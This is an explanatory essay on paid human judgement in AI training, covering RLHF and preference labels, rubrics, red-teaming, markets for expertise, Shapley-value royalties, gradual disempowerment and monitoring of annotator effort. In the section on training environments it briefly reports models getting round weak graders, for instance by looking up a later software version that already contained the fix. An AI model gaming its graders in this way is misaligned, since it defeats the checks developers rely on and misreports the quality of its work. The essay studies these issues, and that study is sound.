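# Paid human contributors in AI improvement, and whether their work preserves oversight

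## How paid human judgement enters AI improvement

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people outside their core staff to write example answers, compare outputs, set grading standards and look for failures. These contributors include crowd workers on online platforms and specialists with long careers. Their judgements are part of a cycle in which a model produces outputs, people or programs judge them, and the developer uses the judgements to train or correct the next version. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that people would probably prefer.

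Paid judgement also affects oversight, the ability of people to notice that a system is wrong or harmful and to change what happens next. If developers kept paying for human judgement indefinitely, many people outside the companies might keep some influence over how AI develops. But they might instead end up approving work they can no longer assess. Which outcome is more likely depends on what contributors see, what developers do with their answers, and how soon a program can supply the same answers more cheaply.

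Most paid judgement enters after pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large pre-trained model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. A model that has also gone through post-training, which is everything developers do after pre-training to make a model useful, answers in two sentences and stops.

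### From one comparison to a changed model

Suppose a contributor reads a message from someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow, along with two answers from the same model. The first briskly tells the person to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The second acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and an early night. The contributor picks the second, and that choice is a preference label.

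A preference label records very little of a contributor's judgement. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each comparison as a prompt, two answers and a label of 0 or 1. Some interfaces collect more detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but according to Lambert, the developers still reduced each response to a binary choice before training on it. The label omits the contributor's reasons, and there is usually no correct choice to check it against, because careful people can disagree about which answer is better.

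The developer gathers many such records and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that gives out a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

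P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

If the warmer answer scores 2.4 and the brisk one 1.4, the difference is 1. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.37, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same result because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the contributor picks the warmer answer and about 1.31 if they pick the brisk one. A label that contradicts the reward model's current prediction therefore changes the model more than a label that confirms it.

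Careless labels weaken this signal. Liu and colleagues model a contributor who judges carefully on some tasks and chooses at random on the others. If careful people would choose the warmer answer 73% of the time and this contributor is careful on half the tasks, the warmer answer gets about 62% of the labels, and a reward model fitted to them would score the two answers 0.47 apart instead of 1. The warmer answer still scores higher, and a developer can make up for the noise by buying more labels. Shared mistakes are harder to fix. If most contributors prefer a confident answer to a correct one, extra labels only reinforce the reward model's error.

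In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard against it can learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimization. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of annotators' judgements, treats the two methods alike in nearly all of its analysis, since both learn from the same human choices.

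Contributors see only a tiny part of what their labels affect. The reward model applies a choice about a nervous speaker to prompts that no contributor has read. Developers also repeat the cycle many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models all keep changing. In a typical small data contract, as Lambert describes it, the supplier delivers labels weekly for six weeks. The developer uses the first batches to improve the instructions, discards much of that data, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

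### Other work that developers pay for

Before any comparisons, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People once wrote most of those answers. Stronger models now write most of them, though Lambert makes an exception for the hardest reasoning problems, where human writers can still add something. People also write the prompts, which determine the subjects a model practises on.

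A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, for grading an answer. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten items include hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as clear organisation and engaging language. Other rubrics give each item a weight and subtract points for common mistakes. A judge model checks each answer against the items and combines the results into a reward, so whoever writes the rubric can influence thousands of grades without reading any of the answers.

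Models increasingly write the rubrics too. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compared general rubrics written by people with rubrics that a model generated for each question. The general rubrics were little better than chance at predicting which of two research reports people preferred, and the question-specific ones were much better. The comparison is not quite fair to the people, because they had written one standard to cover all the questions. People also still had an important role, because the best rubric generators learned from human preferences. Training on those preferences gave an accuracy of nearly 65%, against about 61% for training on a judge model's ratings.

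Other contributors build simulated workplaces for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code, clicking buttons or searching files. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and specialist start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe these environments. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the agent must build a table of revenue by region. Another might be a software project with a bug, where the agent succeeds if a set of tests passes. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result.

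Writing a good task takes knowledge of the job and a sense of what current models can nearly do. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the training algorithm has nothing to compare, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. A second person may have to solve the task blind to show that it is possible. The grader also has to resist cheating. Models have found ways around weak graders, for instance by looking up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. One researcher worried about how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs" (large language models) to do the work.

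Developers also pay people to attack their models, a practice called red-teaming. Testers try to draw out dangerous instructions, abusive language or other failures, and the developer then trains the model to avoid the failures they find. Microsoft AI (2026) reports red-teaming its MAI-Thinking-1 model throughout development to fix weaknesses before release.

Evaluation measures a model without necessarily training it. OpenAI's GDPval test contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that the experts who helped create them averaged 14 years of experience. Evaluation can also mean asking people whether a new version is better to use. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes human preference data as a direct signal of whether higher benchmark scores lead to better experiences for users. A contributor's judgement can influence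 which version a company keeps, even if no model trains on it.

### What replaces a contributor

The most direct substitute for a human preference label is AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgement instead of a person. Anthropic's constitutional AI was an early large-scale example. People wrote a list of principles, called the constitution, but no longer judged each case. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using those principles, and a model then chose which of two answers fitted them better. The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

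Price explains much of the shift from human to synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced a human preference label at about $1.30 and a synthetic example at one or two cents, then compared the two at equal budgets. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, for general helpfulness and for summarising. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data did almost nothing for helpfulness at $1,000, which buys only 769 labels, but results kept improving as the budget grew. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for helpfulness in two of the three models, but it never caught up in summarising.

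A developer on a small budget would start with synthetic data. The experiment is weaker evidence about what human judgement is worth at the top of the field, because it used existing datasets from ordinary annotators, a model scored the results, and neither task needed an expert. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of their synthetic data limited its results, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has the reverse. Human bias is low only by comparison, as Lambert also notes that people tend to favour flattery, length and tidy formatting. But a judge model repeats the same errors at a large scale, and collecting more of its verdicts does not average them out.

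When success can be checked automatically, nobody has to judge each attempt. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with a set of tests, the developer samples many attempts, checks them automatically, trains the model to make the successful ones more likely, and repeats. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it produced the wave of "reasoning" models in 2025. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with faulty rewards, points out that being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. For example, a program can pass every test and still be badly designed in ways a good engineer would notice.

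### How developers divided the work in 2026

Developers differ widely in how they use paid human judgement. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models, trained mainly for coding, whose reinforcement learning stage used only verifiable rewards and no human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a mix of methods. Anthropic trained the models partly on synthetic data from other models and steered them towards its written constitution, but it also engages crowd workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". A leading developer was therefore still buying human comparisons in late 2026, though the card's two-sentence description makes it impossible to tell how many it bought or how much difference they made.

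According to Lambert's survey of the field, models now produce most example answers. Academic studies find that synthetic preference labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers. Some research also supports sending most comparisons to a model and only the difficult ones to people. Barber and Denain found a similar shift among suppliers, as companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now also sell training environments. Demand for human judgement persists, but more of it is now for setting tasks and standards, or for cases where models are unreliable.

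### Three tests for a meaningful role

People can be paid to contribute to AI improvement without having oversight of it. Three tests help to identify the roles that do provide oversight.

The judgement has to be informative, meaning that it is independent of the model's own and sometimes right when the model is wrong. An annotator who flips a coin does not give an informative judgement, and neither does a contractor who copies a chatbot's verdict. An expert who disagrees with the model only once in fifty cases still easily meets the requirement if the model is usually wrong in those cases.

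The judgement also has to change what the developer trains or releases. Developers may buy judgements and never use them. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased preference data probably never reaches a final model.

The role also has to last, meaning that developers still need the judgement, and keep paying for it, after the model has learned from it. RLHF makes this difficult because a reward model is meant to predict what contributors would have chosen. The better it does so, the less useful another label of the same kind becomes. New kinds of task may keep the work going, though not necessarily for the same people.

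A chemist on a six-week contract might notice that a model's favoured answer recommends an unsafe reaction. Her judgement passes the first test because it is informative: she is right and the model is wrong. It fails the other two because the developer discards the early batch containing her label while rewriting the instructions, then switches to a judge model when her contract ends.

In the opposite arrangement, which is easier to mistake for oversight, a company could employ a permanent, well-paid panel with a formal veto over every new version, but give it material that its members cannot evaluate. If they approve whatever they receive, they are rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an independent judgement that could have led to a different result. The panel would last for as long as the company paid for it, but the company would release the same versions without it.

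## The theory of open markets for human knowledge

A review panel set up by one company lasts only as long as that company wants it. An open market might strengthen contributors' position, because they could sell what they know to many buyers and no single developer could end the trade. Two computer scientists proposed such a market in the 1980s, and economists have since argued over a related plan to pay people for their data. Both proposals are mainly about income, but they matter for oversight because unpaid work rarely lasts and because people an economy needs have some power over it.

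### Programs that buy and sell

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) described a software system in which programs pay one another for services and for the use of machines. Miller and Drexler called it agoric, from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. They expected that as networks grew, programs written by different people for different purposes would have to share machines and build on each other's work, and that no central planner would know enough to divide resources among them. Human economies handle a similar problem with prices, and Miller and Drexler wanted to use prices in computing too.

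The basic unit is the object, which can be any self-contained piece of software, from a small routine to a large database. No object can read or alter the contents of another, a property called encapsulation. An object can send messages to another only if it created that object or received access from its own creator or from an object that already had it. It must also pay for the storage and processor time it uses. Encapsulation works roughly like property rights for software, since an owner can sell the use of something without handing it over.

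Machine owners charge objects for storage and processing. Each object passes its costs on to the object or person it serves, and can add a royalty for its creator. Suppose an engineer asks a design service to check a part. The service spends 3 cents on processor time, pays 5 cents to a separate program that calculates stresses, adds 2 cents for its own creator and charges the engineer 10 cents. Nobody has to plan this chain. A service survives if buyers will pay more for it than its inputs cost. Otherwise, it loses money and its owner withdraws it.

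Buyers also need a way to tell good services from bad ones. Miller and Drexler expected specialised reputation services to buy anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. A newcomer without a record could post a cash bond, which it would lose if it performed badly. They said this part of the scheme works only if somebody can judge the correctness and quality of the service. A market in expert judgement often does not meet that condition, because buyers want an expert when they cannot judge the answer themselves.

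People can be both users and suppliers in the system. Users judge whether software objects have served them well, and their spending determines which objects prosper. Miller and Drexler wrote that once objects are "competent to judge success", they can also hire humans to solve problems that need human knowledge or insight. This resembles the current practice of having a model grade routine cases and sending the difficult ones to a person. People have much less control as suppliers than as users, because programs judge their work. A contributor can be in both positions at once, grading a model's answers while another program decides whether to accept the grades.

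### Selling a service and keeping the knowledge

In 1988 software companies mostly sold copies, which Miller and Drexler thought discouraged people from building on each other's work. A simple program might use five sophisticated components, each of which sells for $200. The program would have to cost at least $1,000, because at a lower price people would buy it just to get the components cheaply. Someone who needed it twice a year would do without. If each component instead cost 10 cents per use, one run would cost about 50 cents, and every component's creator would still earn something from it. Miller and Drexler compared this with the first Xerox copier, which was too expensive to sell outright and succeeded when the company charged for its use.

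They made the same argument about knowledge. A buyer who obtains the knowledge itself has no reason to buy again, and can pass it on. So they proposed that people build their knowledge into objects that answer questions for a fee. The owner could then keep the knowledge private for a time and charge close to what each answer was worth to the buyer. To protect it from copying, the object must run on a secure remote machine or sit in a sealed box that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it.

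Developers now sell access to their leading models in much this way, through a network and often by usage. Most contributors, however, sell their preference labels or rubrics permanently, and the developer can train on them, reuse them and charge customers for the resulting service. In an agoric version, a toxicologist would keep control of a review service based on her expertise and collect a fee for each review.

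Encapsulation would protect the toxicologist only partly. It stops a buyer from opening the service and reading what is inside, but every answer reveals a little of the judgement behind it. A developer that bought ten thousand reviews could train a reward model on them to predict her next one. To prevent this, she would need a contract that restricted training and a way to find out whether the developer had broken it.

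### Why firms remain, and why the market did not spread

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why, if markets coordinate so well, companies organise most of their own work by instruction. His answer, which Miller and Drexler adopted, was transaction costs. Buyers and sellers have to find each other, negotiate, keep accounts and establish trust, while a manager inside a firm can simply assign the task. A $2,000 safety review can justify $20 of negotiation, but a preference label costing about $1.30, the price Banerjee and colleagues used, justifies none. Miller and Drexler therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with small objects grouping together into something like firms.

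By the same reasoning, intermediaries should appear in the market for human judgement, because a company that recruits, tests and pays thousands of contributors can spread those costs over many tasks. But such a company also stands between the contributors and the developers, and if only a few exist, contributors may have little choice of buyer even in a formally open market.

Miller and Drexler asked why nobody had already built their system, since an obvious idea that has gone unused may have a hidden flaw. They gave three reasons. Better programming tools had allowed small teams to manage larger programs, so the need for a market was not urgent. In small systems, the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits. And the large research networks of the time served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software gained reputation instead of money. Miller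 and Drexler expected the market to become worthwhile as networks grew.

Networks have grown enormously, and companies now rent out computing by the second, but the components inside most programs still do not charge each other. Other obstacles do not shrink with scale. The cheapest way to offer a valuable table of data may be to run a single copy, but whoever runs it then has a monopoly and can overcharge. Merging the table with the programs that use it prevents this but also eliminates the market between them. Trade between programs that do not trust each other also needs far stronger security than most software has. Building such a market brings little benefit within one organisation, whose parts already cooperate. Markets are more useful between people with different knowledge and aims, so the idea may suit human expertise better than it suited the routines inside a program.

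### Paying people for data

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argued that the user data that trains AI systems should be treated, at least partly, as the product of work. Internet companies had treated it as something they could collect for free in return for free services. Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, made the case for a general audience in *Should we treat data as labor?*, with examples such as tagging a friend in a photograph, telling a voice assistant to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. They argued that payment would spread the gains from AI more widely, encourage people to supply better data, and provide income and a sense of purpose if other jobs disappeared.

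They blamed the lack of payment partly on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that the buyers can hold down the price. Suppose a company pays 1,000 people $1 each and would have to offer $1.10 to attract another 50. If everyone must get the same rate, hiring the 50 costs $155, made up of $55 for the newcomers and $100 in raises for the original 1,000. The company may keep the price at $1 and buy less data, even if the extra data is worth more than the $55 the newcomers would receive.

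One user has no leverage against such a buyer, since a large platform loses almost nothing when a single person leaves. In an extract from their book *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl proposed data unions with three functions: bargaining over pay, certifying the quality of members' data and helping members develop their skills. Members might strike by staying off a platform for a day, or they might access their accounts through the union's own system, which the union could shut off during a strike. The platform would lose advertising revenue as well as data, because its data workers are also its audience. *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, Lanier and Weyl's 2018 essay in the Harvard Business Review, called such organisations "mediators of individual data" and added that each could build a brand on the quality of its members' data.

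Contributors who grade answers for money fit the proposal better than ordinary internet users. They work deliberately and already receive a wage, so their work is clearly labour. Their bargaining position is similar, though, and in one way worse. If they stop work, they withhold only future judgements, because the developer keeps the old labels and the reward model trained on them. A strike by people who make routine comparisons will achieve little if a model can supply an adequate substitute for a cent or two. A union of specialists in a field where models still fail would have much more power, at least until the models improved.

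Another objection is that data rarely belongs to one person. One user's record is valuable for what it reveals about other people, so each person who sells or withholds data affects everyone else. In the Noema essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, which the P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* quotes at length, Prewitt compares individual ownership of data to thousands of people owning separate threads in one blanket. Prewitt imagines coalitions that bargain for millions of members, who vote on decisions and can leave for another coalition. Weyl came to accept part of this criticism. In *A Crossroads, Not an Island* (2019), Hitzig and Weyl conceded that the data chapter of *Radical Markets* had focused too much on individuals, and restated its aim as collective organisation to protect people's economic rights.

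Collective control matters more for oversight than the size of the payment does. Someone paid a few dollars for a year of data has no say in how a developer uses it, but a coalition that can refuse to supply data, or attach conditions to its use, might change what the developer trains.

### Dividing the value

Any royalty scheme needs a rule for dividing what people and machines produce together. Economists and computer scientists often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Establishing the Price of Privacy in Federated Data Trading* (2021) defines a participant's share as the expected value of what that person adds across all the groups they might join. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the participants could arrive, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages each participant's additions.

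Suppose one person supplies a service worth 100 and nobody else can. She adds 100 whatever order people arrive in, so her share is 100. Then a machine learns to supply the same service at no cost. Either of them alone produces 100, and so do both together, because the buyer needs the service only once. She now adds 100 if she arrives before the machine and nothing if she arrives after it. Her share is the average, 50, and the machine's owner gets the other 50.

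*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), which applies the Shapley value to paying copyright owners, lists the four principles behind it. The shares must add up to the whole value. Participants who contribute the same must get the same. Anyone who contributes nothing gets nothing. If two sources of value are combined, each participant's share of the total is the sum of their shares in the two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. In the example, the first two principles are enough to give the person and the machine 50 each, since they are interchangeable and have 100 to divide.

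Meanwhile, her marginal contribution, which is what the buyer would lose if she left today, has fallen from 100 to zero. A buyer with access to the machine has no commercial reason to pay her 50, so she will get it only if a law, a contract or collective pressure makes somebody pay. Even then, the payment would not show that anyone still needed her judgement, because the output would be the same without her.

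The result also depends on what counts as leaving her out. If the machine learned the service from her labels, one could argue that it would not exist without her. It would then be worth nothing on its own, she would add 100 in either order, and her share would return to 100. Much of the case for lasting royalties depends on whether one values a contributor's past work or what she adds now. Paying for past work may well be fair, but it gives her no part in judging the next model.

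When many people contribute, even a generous rule can give each of them a tiny payment. *Fair Allocation in Crowd-Sourced Systems* (2023) calculates the Shapley value for a platform with *n* identical participants who create no value without it. If *f*(*s*) is the value created with *s* participants, the platform's share is the average of *f*(0), *f*(1) and so on up to *f*(*n*), and the participants divide the rest equally. If a million people each add $10 of value, the platform gets half of the $10 million total and each person gets $5.

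Redundant contributions earn far less. If a platform has 99 contributors who would all give the same correct answer, the first answer creates the full value of 100 and the others add nothing. The platform's share is 99, and each contributor gets about a hundredth of a unit. Contributors can therefore earn a substantial Shapley payment for rare knowledge but almost nothing for widely held knowledge, however useful it is in total.

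Each source's contribution is also hard to measure. The copyright proposal values a set of sources by the log probability that a model trained on them would produce a given output. Calculating royalties exactly would require this figure for every possible combination of sources, with a separate model trained for each. Twenty sources have more than a million combinations, so any practical scheme has to estimate the royalties.

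Liu (2020) points out in *Absolute Shapley Value* that a contributor's estimated share can also be negative, because adding an example to the training data can make a model less accurate. He compared keeping the negative number, replacing it with zero and dropping the minus sign. In experiments on a small, standard dataset of iris flowers, dropping the minus sign gave the best measure of how much each example mattered. But paying contributors on that basis would reward someone who damaged the model as much as someone who improved it by the same amount.

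People can also game the calculation. In the example of the person and the machine, the machine's owner could enter an identical copy as a third participant, which would cut the person's share from 50 to about 33 and let the owner collect 67 for the same service. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found this effect with real training data. One party held images of the digits 0 and 8, another held images of 2 and 8, and together they trained a model to recognise all three digits. When the second party entered copies of its data as new participants, its combined share rose and the honest party's fell. A different way of measuring value removed the advantage in that test. A real market would also have to catch near-copies, including chatbot answers that a contributor had reworded.

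### When the knowledge spreads

Miller and Drexler expected that the owner of a piece of knowledge could charge high fees for a while, but that the knowledge would eventually spread and competition would push the price of the service down towards the cost of the computing it used. This temporary profit is the incentive to share knowledge. Under these conditions, a human role can last only if people keep producing knowledge that programs do not yet have, faster than it spreads.

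*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers eventually become able to do all economically valuable work, and that the supply of computing grows without bound. It distinguishes between bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which people value but growth does not depend on. Restrepo lists energy production and science as likely bottlenecks, and crafts and hospitality as possible supplementary work. In the model, computers do all the bottleneck work in the long run, perhaps with some people working alongside them, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would be a poor use of computing.

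Wages do not fall to zero in this model. The value of the computing needed to do a person's job sets a ceiling on their wage. Suppose an hour of work would take 500 units of computing to replicate, and each unit could produce 4 cents' worth of output elsewhere. The hour is then worth at most $20. If 100 people each work an hour at that wage alongside 100,000 units of computing, they earn $2,000 of a total output of $6,000, or a third. If the supply of computing grows a hundredfold, output rises to $402,000, but the workers still earn $2,000, now about 0.5% of the total. Restrepo concludes that wages would on average be higher than before such AI existed, but that labour's share of income would tend to zero.

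A small change to the Shapley example gives the same result. If running the machine costs 2 per service, the machine alone produces a net value of 98, and the person's marginal contribution is 2, the computing cost she saves. A reviewer could keep earning that amount indefinitely for approving work without checking it.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that enough computing can replace any human work. Restrepo applies this even to therapy, suggesting that a sufficiently capable system could make up for the missing human touch. The assumption leaves out work that people want a person to do however good the machine is. If a society decided that only a person may authorise certain uses of AI, no amount of computing could substitute for that person. But the demand for that person's work would come from the rule, and the market would not keep the rule in place.

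### When scarce work gains value

Other economists reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that automation stays incomplete. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) illustrates the argument with corn. Machines have made harvesting so efficient that a pound of kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm, yet a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and retail, where people are still hard to replace. When machines make a task very cheap, little money goes to it, and spending moves to the tasks that are still slow and expensive.

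Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a similar argument in *O-Ring Automation* about the tasks within a job. When tasks depend on each other, automating one changes the value of doing the others well. Suppose a report's value is 100 times the quality of its draft times the quality of its checking, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the draft's quality is 0.5, an expert who raises the quality of checking from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 10. If a model raises the draft's quality to 1, the same improvement in checking adds 20. The expert can also use the time saved on drafting to check more carefully. Labour income can therefore rise when a job is partly automated.

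As models write more and better answers, deciding what to ask for and whether to trust the result could become the scarce part of the work. This is the best economic reason to expect lasting demand for contributors. Developers are shifting towards buying tasks, standards and difficult judgements, which is consistent with it.

But the argument holds only if there is still some necessary task that machines can't do, and people can move into it. AI Frontiers accepts that if machines did everything, their owners would collect nearly all the income. It also warns that AI only slightly better than people could take jobs without making goods much cheaper. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that the fewer tasks a job has, the stronger a firm's incentive to automate all of it. Companies pay a large one-off cost to reorganise around AI, which they recover more easily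 by replacing a job than by speeding up part of one. Grading answers against a fixed rubric involves very few tasks, so by this reasoning firms have a strong incentive to automate it entirely.

A market for human knowledge in AI improvement has a problem that a corn market does not, because contributors train the models that may replace them. Developers can also use a high price for one kind of judgement to identify which skill would be most profitable to automate next.

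### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies, states and cultures if AI replaces their work. According to the paper, these systems serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, the government has less reason to do so.

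This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. Companies enriched by automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect human roles. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, because it would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex.

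They distinguish material comfort from influence. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments, government payments or a universal basic income while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Permanent royalties for contributors might prevent absolute disempowerment but still allow relative disempowerment, because a royalty gives the recipient money but no power to stop a release.

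Rising pay is weak evidence against this argument. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages first rise, as the bottleneck argument predicts, then collapse before automation is complete. High fees for experts today are therefore compatible with both a lasting human role and the early part of a decline.

The argument assumes that AI becomes a better substitute for people in almost every role and that societies fail to protect human influence by other means. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the first assumption, arguing that scenarios of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted AI progress for granted. If progress stalled while people were still necessary, the bottleneck argument would hold for longer, but a stall would help much less if AI had already replaced people in most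 roles. The second assumption can also be challenged because governments can make rules that markets would not. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments would face the same economic pressure.

They also describe how the supply of experts could start to shrink long before machines replace them. If people expect AI to take over a field, fewer will spend years training for it, and firms will invest less in teaching them. A market that pays well for scarce judgement could counter this, but only if newcomers believe the high pay will last beyond their training. A medical student has to decide whether to train many years before she can sell her judgement, and the developer who buys it may offer only a six-week contract.

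## The theory of paying for judgements that are hard to check

Good pay can attract experts, but it does not by itself make them careful. Each preference label a developer buys is just a zero or a one, so a label that took five minutes of thought looks the same as one that took two seconds. Economists call this problem hidden effort. The contributor has to do the thinking, while the developer gets most of the benefit and cannot see how much thinking was done.

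An employer who cannot watch the work can often inspect the product instead. This works badly for preference labels, which usually have no correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the developer cannot judge a contributor by the finished model either, because the model is trained on many people's labels and often on synthetic data.

In the coin-flip model of careless work, η (eta) is the share of items a contributor judges carefully. The contributor chooses η, and the developer has to infer it from the labels.

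### Checking without an answer key

The usual check is to have an expert label a sample of the same items and count how often the contributor agrees. In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, 73% of careful people would pick the warmer answer. If the expert's choice follows the same odds, a careful contributor agrees with the expert about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time. A few dozen checks cannot reliably distinguish the careful contributor from the coin-flipper.

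Liu and colleagues used four public preference datasets to calculate how many items an inspector would have to check to tell a fully careful contributor from a partly careless one. They assumed an ideal inspector who knows what share of people prefer each answer. On three of the datasets, this inspector still had to check between 100 and 500 items. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a contributor labels 1,000 items a week, checking a few hundred of them is hardly practical. A company that could afford that many expert labels could train on them instead, and it would still need a way to check the expert.

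Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency checking instead, in which the developer shows a contributor some items twice and counts how often the two labels match. If careful people give the same answer 99% of the time, the gap between them and people who answer at random grows from 11 percentage points to 49. The developer compares each contributor only with their own earlier answers, so differences in taste no longer matter and the developer does not need an expert.

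The method depends heavily on the assumption that careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or who copies a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time, will match their own earlier labels perfectly without reading the answers. The 99% figure is also an assumption, and a conscientious person could easily change their mind about a close comparison. Self-consistency checks can catch random clicking, but a high score is weak evidence of judgement.

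### What imperfect checks cost

Developers can turn either kind of check into pay. Liu and colleagues compare the developer's payoff under such a contract with an ideal case in which the developer can see η directly. The difference is the loss from imperfect monitoring, and it depends on two quantities. One is n, the number of items the developer checks. The other is I, the Fisher information, which measures how much a single checked item reveals about η. If P is the probability of passing a check, then

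I = (dP/dη)² / [P(1 − P)]

The numerator is large when extra care makes a pass much more likely, and the denominator is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. For a contributor who is careful on 90% of items, I is about 4.3 for the self-consistency check above and about 0.046 for the expert check. One repeated item is then about as informative as 90 expert comparisons, provided that careless contributors choose between answers as if by coin flip.

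Under linear pay, each additional pass adds the same amount to the contributor's earnings, and the developer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(In). Under a two-level bonus, the contributor receives a fixed extra sum for reaching a threshold, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(In log n). Raising the number of checked items from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 4 under linear pay but only about 2.3 under the bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate, although another contract might have a smaller constant. A developer cannot work out from these rates alone how many dollars it is losing at 100 checks.

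The bonus does worse because extra care affects the payment mainly when a contributor is close to the threshold. More checks make the test more precise, so a contributor who is well above the threshold can ease off until failure becomes a real risk. In earlier models, the loss under a bonus fell exponentially, which is much faster, but contributors could choose from only a few fixed levels of effort. People can vary their care by small degrees, so the slower rate is probably more realistic.

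This loss comes entirely from the contributor's dislike of risk. Chance affects the result of any check, and a risk-averse person wants compensation for uncertain pay. If contributors cared only about their average earnings, and if pay could fall as low as the contract required, a linear contract would reach the ideal no matter how few items the developer checked. But people who rely on this work for their rent are unlikely to be indifferent to risk.

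### Gold questions and the price of care

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with real tasks to test whether a contributor is being careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for these questions. The answer should be close to certain, because a wrong response to a 50/50 question does not show carelessness. The question should also look like the real tasks, or contributors will save their attention for the tests. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

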